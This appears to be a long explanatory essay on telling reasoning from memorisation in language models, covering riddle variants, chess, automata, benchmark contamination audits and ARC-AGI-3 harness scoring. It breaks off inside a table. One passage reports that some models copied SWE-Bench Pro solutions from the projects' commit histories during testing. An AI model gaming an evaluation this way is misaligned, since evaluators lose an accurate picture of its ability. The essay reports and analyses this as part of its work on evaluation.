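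One reasonable worry is that the riddles are ambiguous. Someone who asks "How is this possible?" usually thinks there is something to explain, so a reader may look for a hidden catch. Some of the problems also had more than one good answer, since the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues therefore accepted valid alternatives, and found the same overall pattern when they counted only the intended answers.

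The researchers also gave the problems to 100 adults, who answered six each with no time limit. Unlike the models, the adults did better on the look-alikes (80.5% correct) than on the genuine riddles (50.5%). They looked for a trick in 11.6% of the look-alikes, compared with 49.7% for the models. Most people therefore understood the changed wording as intended, so ambiguity cannot explain most of the models' errors.

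The human results do not rule out that people would also answer from habit. The researchers dropped eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had memorized many of the riddles. A person who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also give the old answer to the new version. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and let the models reason before answering, because this experiment limited them to one answer and a one-sentence explanation.

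Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be sensible, since most riddles online have one, but they argue that a model acting on this expectation has still failed to check what the question requires. That seems right about the answers they collected, but those answers show only what a model does by default. A model with a bad default may still be able to reason when a tester warns it or gives it more time.

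Testers can check directly whether a model understood an altered rule by asking it simple side questions, as Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did. If a model can count in base 9 but still adds in base 10, it probably did not misunderstand the instructions.

### Unfamiliar or just harder?

Some researchers compare whole groups of familiar and unfamiliar problems instead of matching them one by one. This includes a wider range of problems, but the unfamiliar group may also be harder.

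*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* uses three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contains positions that were reached by playing ten random moves for each side and are absent from the database, though they still look somewhat like normal games. The third contains positions with the pieces on random squares. The models received each position as a line of text and had to suggest the best move.

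The same rules decide whether a move is legal in all three sets of positions, so a player who has mastered them might need more time on an unfamiliar board but should not break them more often. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of the common openings, 8.2% of the positions from random play and 51.6% of the randomly arranged boards. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6, also at its lowest setting, were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude ran out of space to answer on 40% of the randomly arranged boards. Excluding those cases, its illegal-move rate on these boards was 54.3%.

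The player to move was also in check on 54% of the random boards, but in only 0.4% of the common openings. A player in check may only make moves that end the check, so many normally legal moves are illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning suggested illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and in 0.9% of those without one, so an unfamiliar arrangement alone hardly affected this model's grasp of the rules. The older models did worse on random boards even without a check. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves, for example, rose from 32.7% after random play to 51.7% on random boards.

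GPT-5's choice of moves worsened more than its grasp of the rules. With moderate reasoning, it lost the equivalent of about an eighth of a pawn per move in common openings and three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, on random boards. The researchers did not test people on these positions, but they cite an experiment in which experts and novices looking for checks made errors less than 1% of the time, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. That suggests people keep to the rules on strange boards, but it isn't evidence that they would find good moves there.

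*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem from computer science. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine that reads a string of letters one at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each letter either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state that its designer marked as accepting. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

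The models had to design automata that accept exactly the strings that fit a description. All the models scored 100% on 50 factual questions about the subject, so they knew the definitions. They were then given 90 exercises with solutions available online and 180 new ones. The researchers wrote 60 of the new exercises by hand and produced the other 120 by generating random automata and working out which strings each one accepts.

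| Model | Exercises available online | New exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |

All three models could design an automaton for strings whose third-to-last letter is a, but all three failed when the description required the fourth-to-last letter to be a and also ruled out "bb" anywhere before an a. This small change in wording requires the solver to track two conditions at once. Of the new exercises, 41% were in the hardest group, while the online exercises were mostly standard patterns. Much of the gap between scores on the two sets could therefore come from difficulty.

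Shelat and colleagues also gave hints after a failure, starting with examples of strings that the model's automaton handled wrongly. This first hint fixed 57% to 85% of the failures on easy exercises, depending on the model, which suggests that many of these failures were misreadings or slips. On the hardest exercises, 39% to 54% of the failures remained after three hints. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the new exercises also rose from 29% to 54% when the researchers prompted it to try several standard methods of construction. The low scores are good evidence that these models did not reliably transfer what they knew, but weaker evidence of what they could do at best.

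### Solving a family once or every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested current models on much easier questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. To limit leaks, the company published only 112 of the prompts.

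The exam separates what a model can do at least once from what it does every time. A model with a 50% chance of answering a prompt correctly has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of succeeding all four times. A family counts as solved every time only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

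The five best of the 18 models solved every family at least once, and solved an average of 85.8% of families every time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of individual models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers correct and 92.4% of families solved every time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 80.5% of families every time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7%, and the weakest model solved 18.6%.

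If Astra's errors were spread at random across families, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of them (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families.

Those weak spots probably come more from perception than from reasoning. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the prompts include an image. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. A model that sees five mugs instead of four can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

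To expose failures, the researchers also chose only original questions that at least one of five older models got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores do not show how often models fail on everyday questions. Human raters answered the original questions to check that they were clear. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each one correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below Astra's single-answer score. If a person's slips were independent and equally common on every question, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Human slips may be concentrated on certain questions too, but testing this would require people to answer the same question families repeatedly.

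## Contaminated benchmarks and ways to make a task new

Testers can compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones only if they know which problems were in the model's training data, and they rarely know this. Companies seldom publish their training data, and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that was new when it was released may be in the next model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the term also covers training data that contains close variants of the test items or information about how the test works.

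### Three ways to prepare for a test

A benchmark might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137, leaving out the multiples of 7. If a web page with this question and its answer, 8,123, gets into the training text, the item has leaked. Reddy and Karmakar list several ways this can happen: through the benchmark's own files, through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, through collections of worked examples that companies use in later training, and through deliberate inclusion by developers who want a high score.

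A model can also get dense practice, which means training on so many tasks of the same type that everything in the test is close to something it has seen. There are 18,069 problems like this one in which the last number is from 50 to 1,000 and the solver must leave out the multiples of a number from 2 to 20. A short program can generate all of them, with answers. A model that trains on half of them will have seen many problems similar to the test question, even if its developers removed the question itself.

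Finally, the training text may describe the test. A model that recalls the paper about Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, may also recall how the testers keep score. The scoring method doesn't give the model answers, but recalling the paper can help it identify which mistakes would lower its score, or recognize that it is being tested.

Each problem needs its own remedy, because deleting leaked questions from the training data does not undo the effect of training on many similar questions, and keeping the questions secret does not help much if the scoring rules are public.

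### Looking for traces

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. Outsiders usually can't do that, so Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead. They used 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam, taking nine from each of its 57 subjects. They searched for the first 150 characters of each question, then checked the top five results for every run of eight consecutive words from the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of these runs. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

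This method misses copies with small changes in wording. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words, so four matches are enough to meet the first condition. But if the copy on a web page differs only in the 7th and 14th words, none of the 13 runs match, because each includes at least one of those words. The search also misses translations. It can also flag a question that the model never saw, since the page may have appeared after training or the company may have filtered it out.

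In their audit, Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about 4 percentage points to scores. They multiplied accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). They did not measure this effect on these models, so the estimate is reliable only if the factor is accurate.

Testers can also check for contamination by asking the model to fill in hidden parts of a benchmark's questions. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each question, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. A person can know a subject well without knowing which wrong answers an examiner chose, so a model that restores them may have seen the exam. In a second version, they hid the longest important word in the question. They flagged a question if the model restored at least half of the hidden option's words or the exact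 hidden word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

| Model | Wrong option restored exactly | At least half of its words restored | Hidden word restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

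Much of this could be guesswork. If three of the options are "a rise in supply", "a fall in supply" and "a rise in demand", a reader can work out that the fourth is "a fall in demand". Even the wrong guess "a fall in prices" would count, because it shares three of its four words with the correct answer. For the hidden word, the audit's baseline is a random choice from the whole vocabulary, which would succeed about 0.002% of the time, but any fluent reader does far better by using the context. A fairer baseline would be the result of the same probe on newly written questions.

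DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring fault. The model did best on partial matches but never restored an option or a word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it had stored the ideas in the questions without their wording. A simpler explanation is that it surrounded its answers with extra text, which would prevent exact matches and make partial ones easier. It also got only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions right in another of their experiments, when guessing among the four options would get about 25%.

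The web search and the hidden-option probe ranked four broad subject groups in the same order, with science and technology the most contaminated, which supports the audit. Two unrelated rankings would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. However, technical wording may be easier to guess even without contamination. The probe can also miss contamination, for example when a model learned a question from a page that gave only the right answer.

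Verbatim completion, the method that revealed Qwen's memory of MATH-500, is harder to pass by guessing. A model that finishes a long and unusual passage word for word has almost certainly seen it, though completing a short or formulaic passage is much weaker evidence. Failing to complete a passage is little evidence that the model hasn't seen the problem, because companies train models not to recite some texts, a model may respond to one prompt and not another, and it may have learned a solution without the wording of the question.

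A very quick answer can come partly from internal calculation as well as from memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cut off models' written reasoning and asked for the answer straight away. In widely used languages such as English, the models often solved about a fifth of the school maths problems with no written reasoning, but early answers largely disappeared on competition problems. The paper found some memorisation but concluded that the models had also done part of the calculation internally.

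The last common method compares a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Suppose a model trained on data up to the end of 2025 scores 80% on problems from 2025 and 62% on problems from 2026. The 18-point drop could come from contamination, from the 2026 problems being harder, or from both. An older model that could not have seen either set scores 60% and 50%, so difficulty may account for about 10 of the 18 points. The method can also miss contamination, because a new problem may closely resemble an older one and companies sometimes add recent data late in training.

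### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether models could repair software. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, then edits the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

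In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the problem report. For example, one task required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the bug perfectly but chose another name would fail.

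These faults turned some tasks into accidental memory tests. Their problem reports leave out something the solver needs, so a model that passes has either guessed it or learned it elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a Django setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this setting around version 4.1.

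Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score's 6-point rise over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 successes may not have come from leaked solutions, because a programmer who knew Django well might also remember the setting.

OpenAI then automated the search for prompts that would get a model to reveal what it had memorized. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model judged how much each revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had disclosed too much.

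Some of these examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of a fix after a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, but a good programmer could have guessed much of that fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the original code word for word, which is much harder to guess. Gemini 3 Flash must have relied on memory, because it produced the details of the problem and the exact code change from only the task's identification number.

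OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks in training. Its examples don't show how many points this added to their scores, and the company acknowledged that it had probed models of unequal ability. Still, when the best models differ by a few points, even a small amount of contamination could change their ranking.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

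*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable without guessing or remembering what the projects' maintainers had done. If so, a model that did neither could score at most 76% to 85%, and a model that scored 80.3% might have passed some tasks by guessing or remembering.

### Dense practice on ARC

The ARC Prize Foundation built its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, to resist memorisation. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every task is different, and the foundation keeps the official test tasks private.

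*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, describes how a developer could get around these precautions. A model invents new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the model then trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this loop can produce millions of tasks, so the model practises on something close to most of the private tasks even though they stay secret.

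The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores each colour as a digit, and the model received only grids of digits. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Even given ARC's ten colours, random guessing would match both digits correctly only once in 90 times.

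So Gemini had almost certainly learned from ARC material. It is less clear whether the model had practised on huge numbers of ARC-like tasks. The colour code is public, and a model could learn it from a few program files or articles without solving any tasks. The evidence fits such practice, but it also fits leaked public examples or knowledge of the test's format.

A student who does thousands of exercises has learned a real skill, so some people might not count dense practice as contamination. But as Chollet argued, skill gained this way need not carry over to anything new.

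### Private, recent and generated tasks

Keeping test tasks private prevents most direct leaks. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation shows half of the private games only to a few partners. It uses the other half to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' computers. It never reports official scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

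A private task gives little protection against dense practice if it closely resembles the public ones. The foundation therefore made its private games different, and also harder, so a lower score on them could reflect either the new mechanics or the extra difficulty. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tasks harder to find. The LessWrong audit was possible because outsiders could read the SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

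Another approach is to write tasks after a model's training cut-off. This works until the tasks enter the training data of the next generation of models. It also fails if a model can find the solution during the test, because it can then copy an answer it hasn't memorised instead of working it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark for that reason.

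A program can generate new questions for every test, but only within a limited range, and developers can train a model on questions from the same program or a similar one. The 18,069 sums are an extreme case, because a tester could pick one that no model has seen and still find out only whether the model has learned the template. Adding rules to the generator means developers need more examples to cover its tasks densely, but it usually makes the tasks harder too.

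### Measuring likeness by program length

Two games can look different and still need the same solution. The ARC Prize Foundation checks for this by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program can solve both games and is at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the designers treat the games as probably too alike.

For example, suppose one game takes a program of 400 lines and another takes 500. If the games had nothing in common, a joint program would be close to 900 lines long, so a joint program of 450 lines or fewer is a warning.

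The check is more lenient than it looks. A program that solves both games also solves the longer one, so if the longer game needs at least 500 lines, every joint program does too, and the check can never give a warning. A warning at 450 lines is possible only if the original 500-line program was longer than necessary. A pair with a 550-line joint program would pass, even though the joint program saves 350 lines. That saving is 88% of the shorter program's length, which suggests that a player who had mastered the longer game would have little left to learn. Comparing the saving with the length of the shorter program would catch such pairs.

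False alarms are also possible, because a short program that tries every sequence of moves might solve two small games that a person would find quite different. The result also depends on the programming language, and on the programmer's skill, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program.

This check compares ARC's games with one another. The designers also try to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but they can't compare a new game with everything in a model's training data.

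### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is an unusually good control against leaks because no solution exists to leak. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

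No model could have memorised this proof, but Claude did not necessarily find it by independent reasoning. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. Alpöge also released it without an explanatory paper, so it is hard to judge how much of the argument combines known ideas and how much is new.

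In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the result a real conceptual advance because the system did not rely on brute-force search and introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. He added that it still drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature. Under the standard suggested earlier, choosing a new combination because it fits the problem counts as reasoning, so his description is stronger evidence of reasoning than it might seem.

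Open problems have weaknesses as a test. Nobody knows how hard they are until someone solves them, and a problem may only appear open because its solution is in a forgotten paper. Successes also get far more attention than failures. If a company tried 1,000 minor problems and its system had a 0.5% chance of solving each with standard techniques, it could expect five new proofs. Luck of this kind would be a much less plausible explanation for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have tried standard techniques on it for more than 160 years.

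In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as benchmarks. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, earlier that week. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding.

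Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because mathematicians had to find new methods to do it. Others then spent years simplifying those methods until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a fast supply of answers will cut this process short, leaving a growing list of statements known to be true or false but few new ideas that people understand.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that understanding is what matters but says mathematicians' idea of it has changed before. They already accept proofs that rely on computers, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in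 the same way.

Both sides are mainly concerned with what people understand, and neither claims that the models merely imitate. A proof that nobody yet understands could still come from good reasoning. But the medallists' point also weakens the inference that a model has insight because it solved a problem. People made that inference because they knew how humans solve problems, and a system that can test vast numbers of possibilities may not need the same insight.

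### Models that know only the past

Researchers can make a known problem new to a model by limiting what the model has read. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model with a 1911 knowledge cut-off and testing whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he presented in 1915. The model would have some of Einstein's advantages, including his special theory of relativity from 1905. Testers would also know the right answer, which they don't when they set an open problem.

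No model has yet passed a test of this kind. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum mechanics and relativity. Its best answer came when Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The answer suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, close to the modern idea of light quanta. But the model did not build on this, and 张 reports that it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

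The model had help even with its good answer. Physicists before 1900 knew of many unexplained effects, and Hla chose one that later turned out to be important. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which Einstein thought of only in 1907. A tester who knows the answer can guide a model by choosing which questions to ask. Testers could reduce this problem by mixing the important clues with many puzzles that led nowhere.

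Keeping newer text out of historical training data is also difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie doubts there will be a second world war and imagines 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. But 张 writes that the team found it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Libraries record some dates wrongly, and scanning can mix newer text with old.

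The team also measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of events from different years. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their finding that the descriptions became more improbable after the cut-off, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The gradual rise could mean that some later text leaked into the training data, or that the events of 1935 were easier to anticipate from 1930 than those of 1960. The curve alone therefore cannot show that the data is clean.

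Later training can also leak recent information into a model, because the examples that teach it to hold a conversation usually come from the present. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that talkie's chat version learned from questions and answers from reference works published before 1931.

talkie might fail to discover something simply because of its size. It trained on 260 billion tokens, while some Qwen models trained on up to 36 trillion, nearly 140 times as many. Too little text from before 1911 may survive to train a model as capable as the best current ones. If the data were clean, a success would be strong evidence of discovery, but failures by small models would be weak evidence about what a large model could do.

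Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that the obstacle is more basic. He thinks neither deduction, which works out the consequences of a rule, nor induction, which finds a rule in many examples, could have produced general relativity. Einstein had too little data for induction, and his starting assumptions did not follow from anything. He needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the mathematics if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not arrive at them without some model of the physical world.

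This is an argument about how language models are built, and a clean success on the 1911 test would refute it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture already counts slightly against it, if Mullainathan is right that the system introduced new abstractions. But those abstractions helped settle a question someone else had asked, while Einstein had to decide which facts needed a new explanation.

Researchers can avoid historical documents by inventing the data. In July 2026, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Because they knew the systems shared this law, they could check whether the model had found it. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

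## Unfamiliar games without instructions

Testers can also invent a small world with its own rules and see whether a model works out those rules by acting in it. ARC-AGI-3 does this with 135 short video games that come with no explanation of their rules or goals. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

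### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees it as a picture, while a language model receives it as text, with a code for each cell's colour. Each game allows some or all of seven actions: five key presses, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. The game waits for the player to act, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers tried to rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has. Players may need to know that objects persist, collide, fall and bounce, that a shape can be symmetrical or lie inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no numbers, letters, conventions such as green for "go", or pictures of familiar things.

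In an invented example, the first level shows a red square, two blue blocks in separate corridors and two hollow blue outlines. The player presses each of the five keys once. Four move the red square, and the fifth does nothing visible. When the red square moves into the upper block, the block slides one cell to the right. Anyone who knows Sokoban, an old puzzle game about pushing crates onto marked squares, will recognise this. But the lower block also moves one cell to the left, which would not happen in Sokoban.

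The player might guess that the blocks always move in opposite directions, and can test this by pushing the upper block from the other side to see whether the lower one now moves right. The outlines are the same size as the blocks, so the blocks probably belong inside them, though only the end of the level would confirm it.

The upper block starts five cells from its outline. The lower block starts three cells from its own, which is against a wall. Five pushes will finish the level if the wall stops the lower block while the upper one keeps moving. The player hasn't yet seen a block meet a wall, so this plan includes a guess. If the upper block doesn't move on the fourth push, the player has to revise the rule and plan again.

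On the second level, the fifth key makes both blocks move in the same direction. A player who remembers only the winning moves from the first level is now stuck, but one who understood how the blocks are linked only has to learn what the fifth key does. Levels in the real games also build on earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* divides the work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

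A player can win some first levels by luck, because the designers made them easy on purpose. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers allowed random play at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, so luck is not a plausible explanation for finishing a whole game.

### Counting actions

The foundation set its human baselines by testing members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished it on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, not that everyone can finish every game.

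A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the formula is:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took. An unfinished level scores 0. Suppose the baseline for the first level of the block game is 30 actions. A model uses 10 actions to test the keys, 10 to find out how the blocks are linked and 20 to finish the level. Its total is 40 actions, so it scores (30/40)², or about 56%. With 60 actions, it would score 25%.

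Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. A model that finishes the first three levels at 56.25% each and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.5625 / 15 = 22.5% for the game. The 1.15 in the formula limits the credit for beating people on one level, and a further cap prevents an efficient start from making up for unfinished levels.

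The baseline is a harder standard than the word "median" may suggest, because it excludes people who got stuck. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher count of the middle two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

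The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can write thousands of words before pressing a key without lowering its score, so the score reflects how much a player had to try, not how much computing it used to decide. This measure is narrower than Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, but it penalises players that try everything. In a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture finished 18 levels and won with a score of 12.58%. It mostly explored as widely as it could to find solutions by chance.

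### Early failures

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four models in the launch results. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using as many actions as the human baseline, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The four models must therefore have failed most of the first levels or taken several times as many actions as people.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better than the models before them, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation read the models' reasoning alongside their moves and found three common failures. The models often saw what an action did but did not turn it into a general rule. Sometimes they beat a level without learning what had worked. They also mistook a game for another one from their training data. In the block game, for example, a player making this mistake might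 assume the game was Sokoban and ignore the lower block.

We would expect a model that is imitating to make that last mistake. Starting with a guess based on a familiar game can be useful, and people do it too, but a player who is reasoning should drop the guess when the new game contradicts it.

### What the model could remember

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was so low, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers examined the attempts and blamed much of the model's confusion on the harness.

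The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, but Sol could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes. In the block game, these would show that it had pushed the upper block from the right, but perhaps not that it had done so to test whether the blocks were linked.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most about 42 grids. In a long game, the model could easily lose the messages that record what it discovered on the first level.

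OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and when the history grew too long, it replaced the older part with a summary, which it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI reports only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that makes the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model checks the program against what has happened so far in the game, then uses it to plan.

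| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What it gives the model | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's, July 2026 | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Earlier reasoning, with summaries of older play | 38.3% |
| Schema | A procedure for writing, testing and using a program of the rules | 95.35% |

The Schema figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they design a harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several more systems that reached 99% or 100% on those games in July. One of them, Retrodict, requires the model to show that a proposed rule would have predicted the recorded history before taking another action.

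Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that success with a harness built for particular games is weak evidence of performance on new ones. But neither of these two games was among the original three, so the Duke harness did help on at least one new game.

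The foundation concluded from the same result that models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Duke result does not settle this, because the harness let the model run code to pick out and transform parts of earlier grids, which may have helped it perceive the grids as well as remember them. If perception is the main obstacle, a low score reveals less about reasoning.

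### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, ARC Prize's policy was to report official scores without any special harness, because it thought a generally intelligent system should not need outside help with each new kind of task. By September it had decided to publish results under two conditions, which its testing policy now describes as answering different questions.

The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface. The model chooses what notes to write, and the harness carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's own company. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and summarised long histories, much as OpenAI had done with Sol in July.

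ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports these scores on private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
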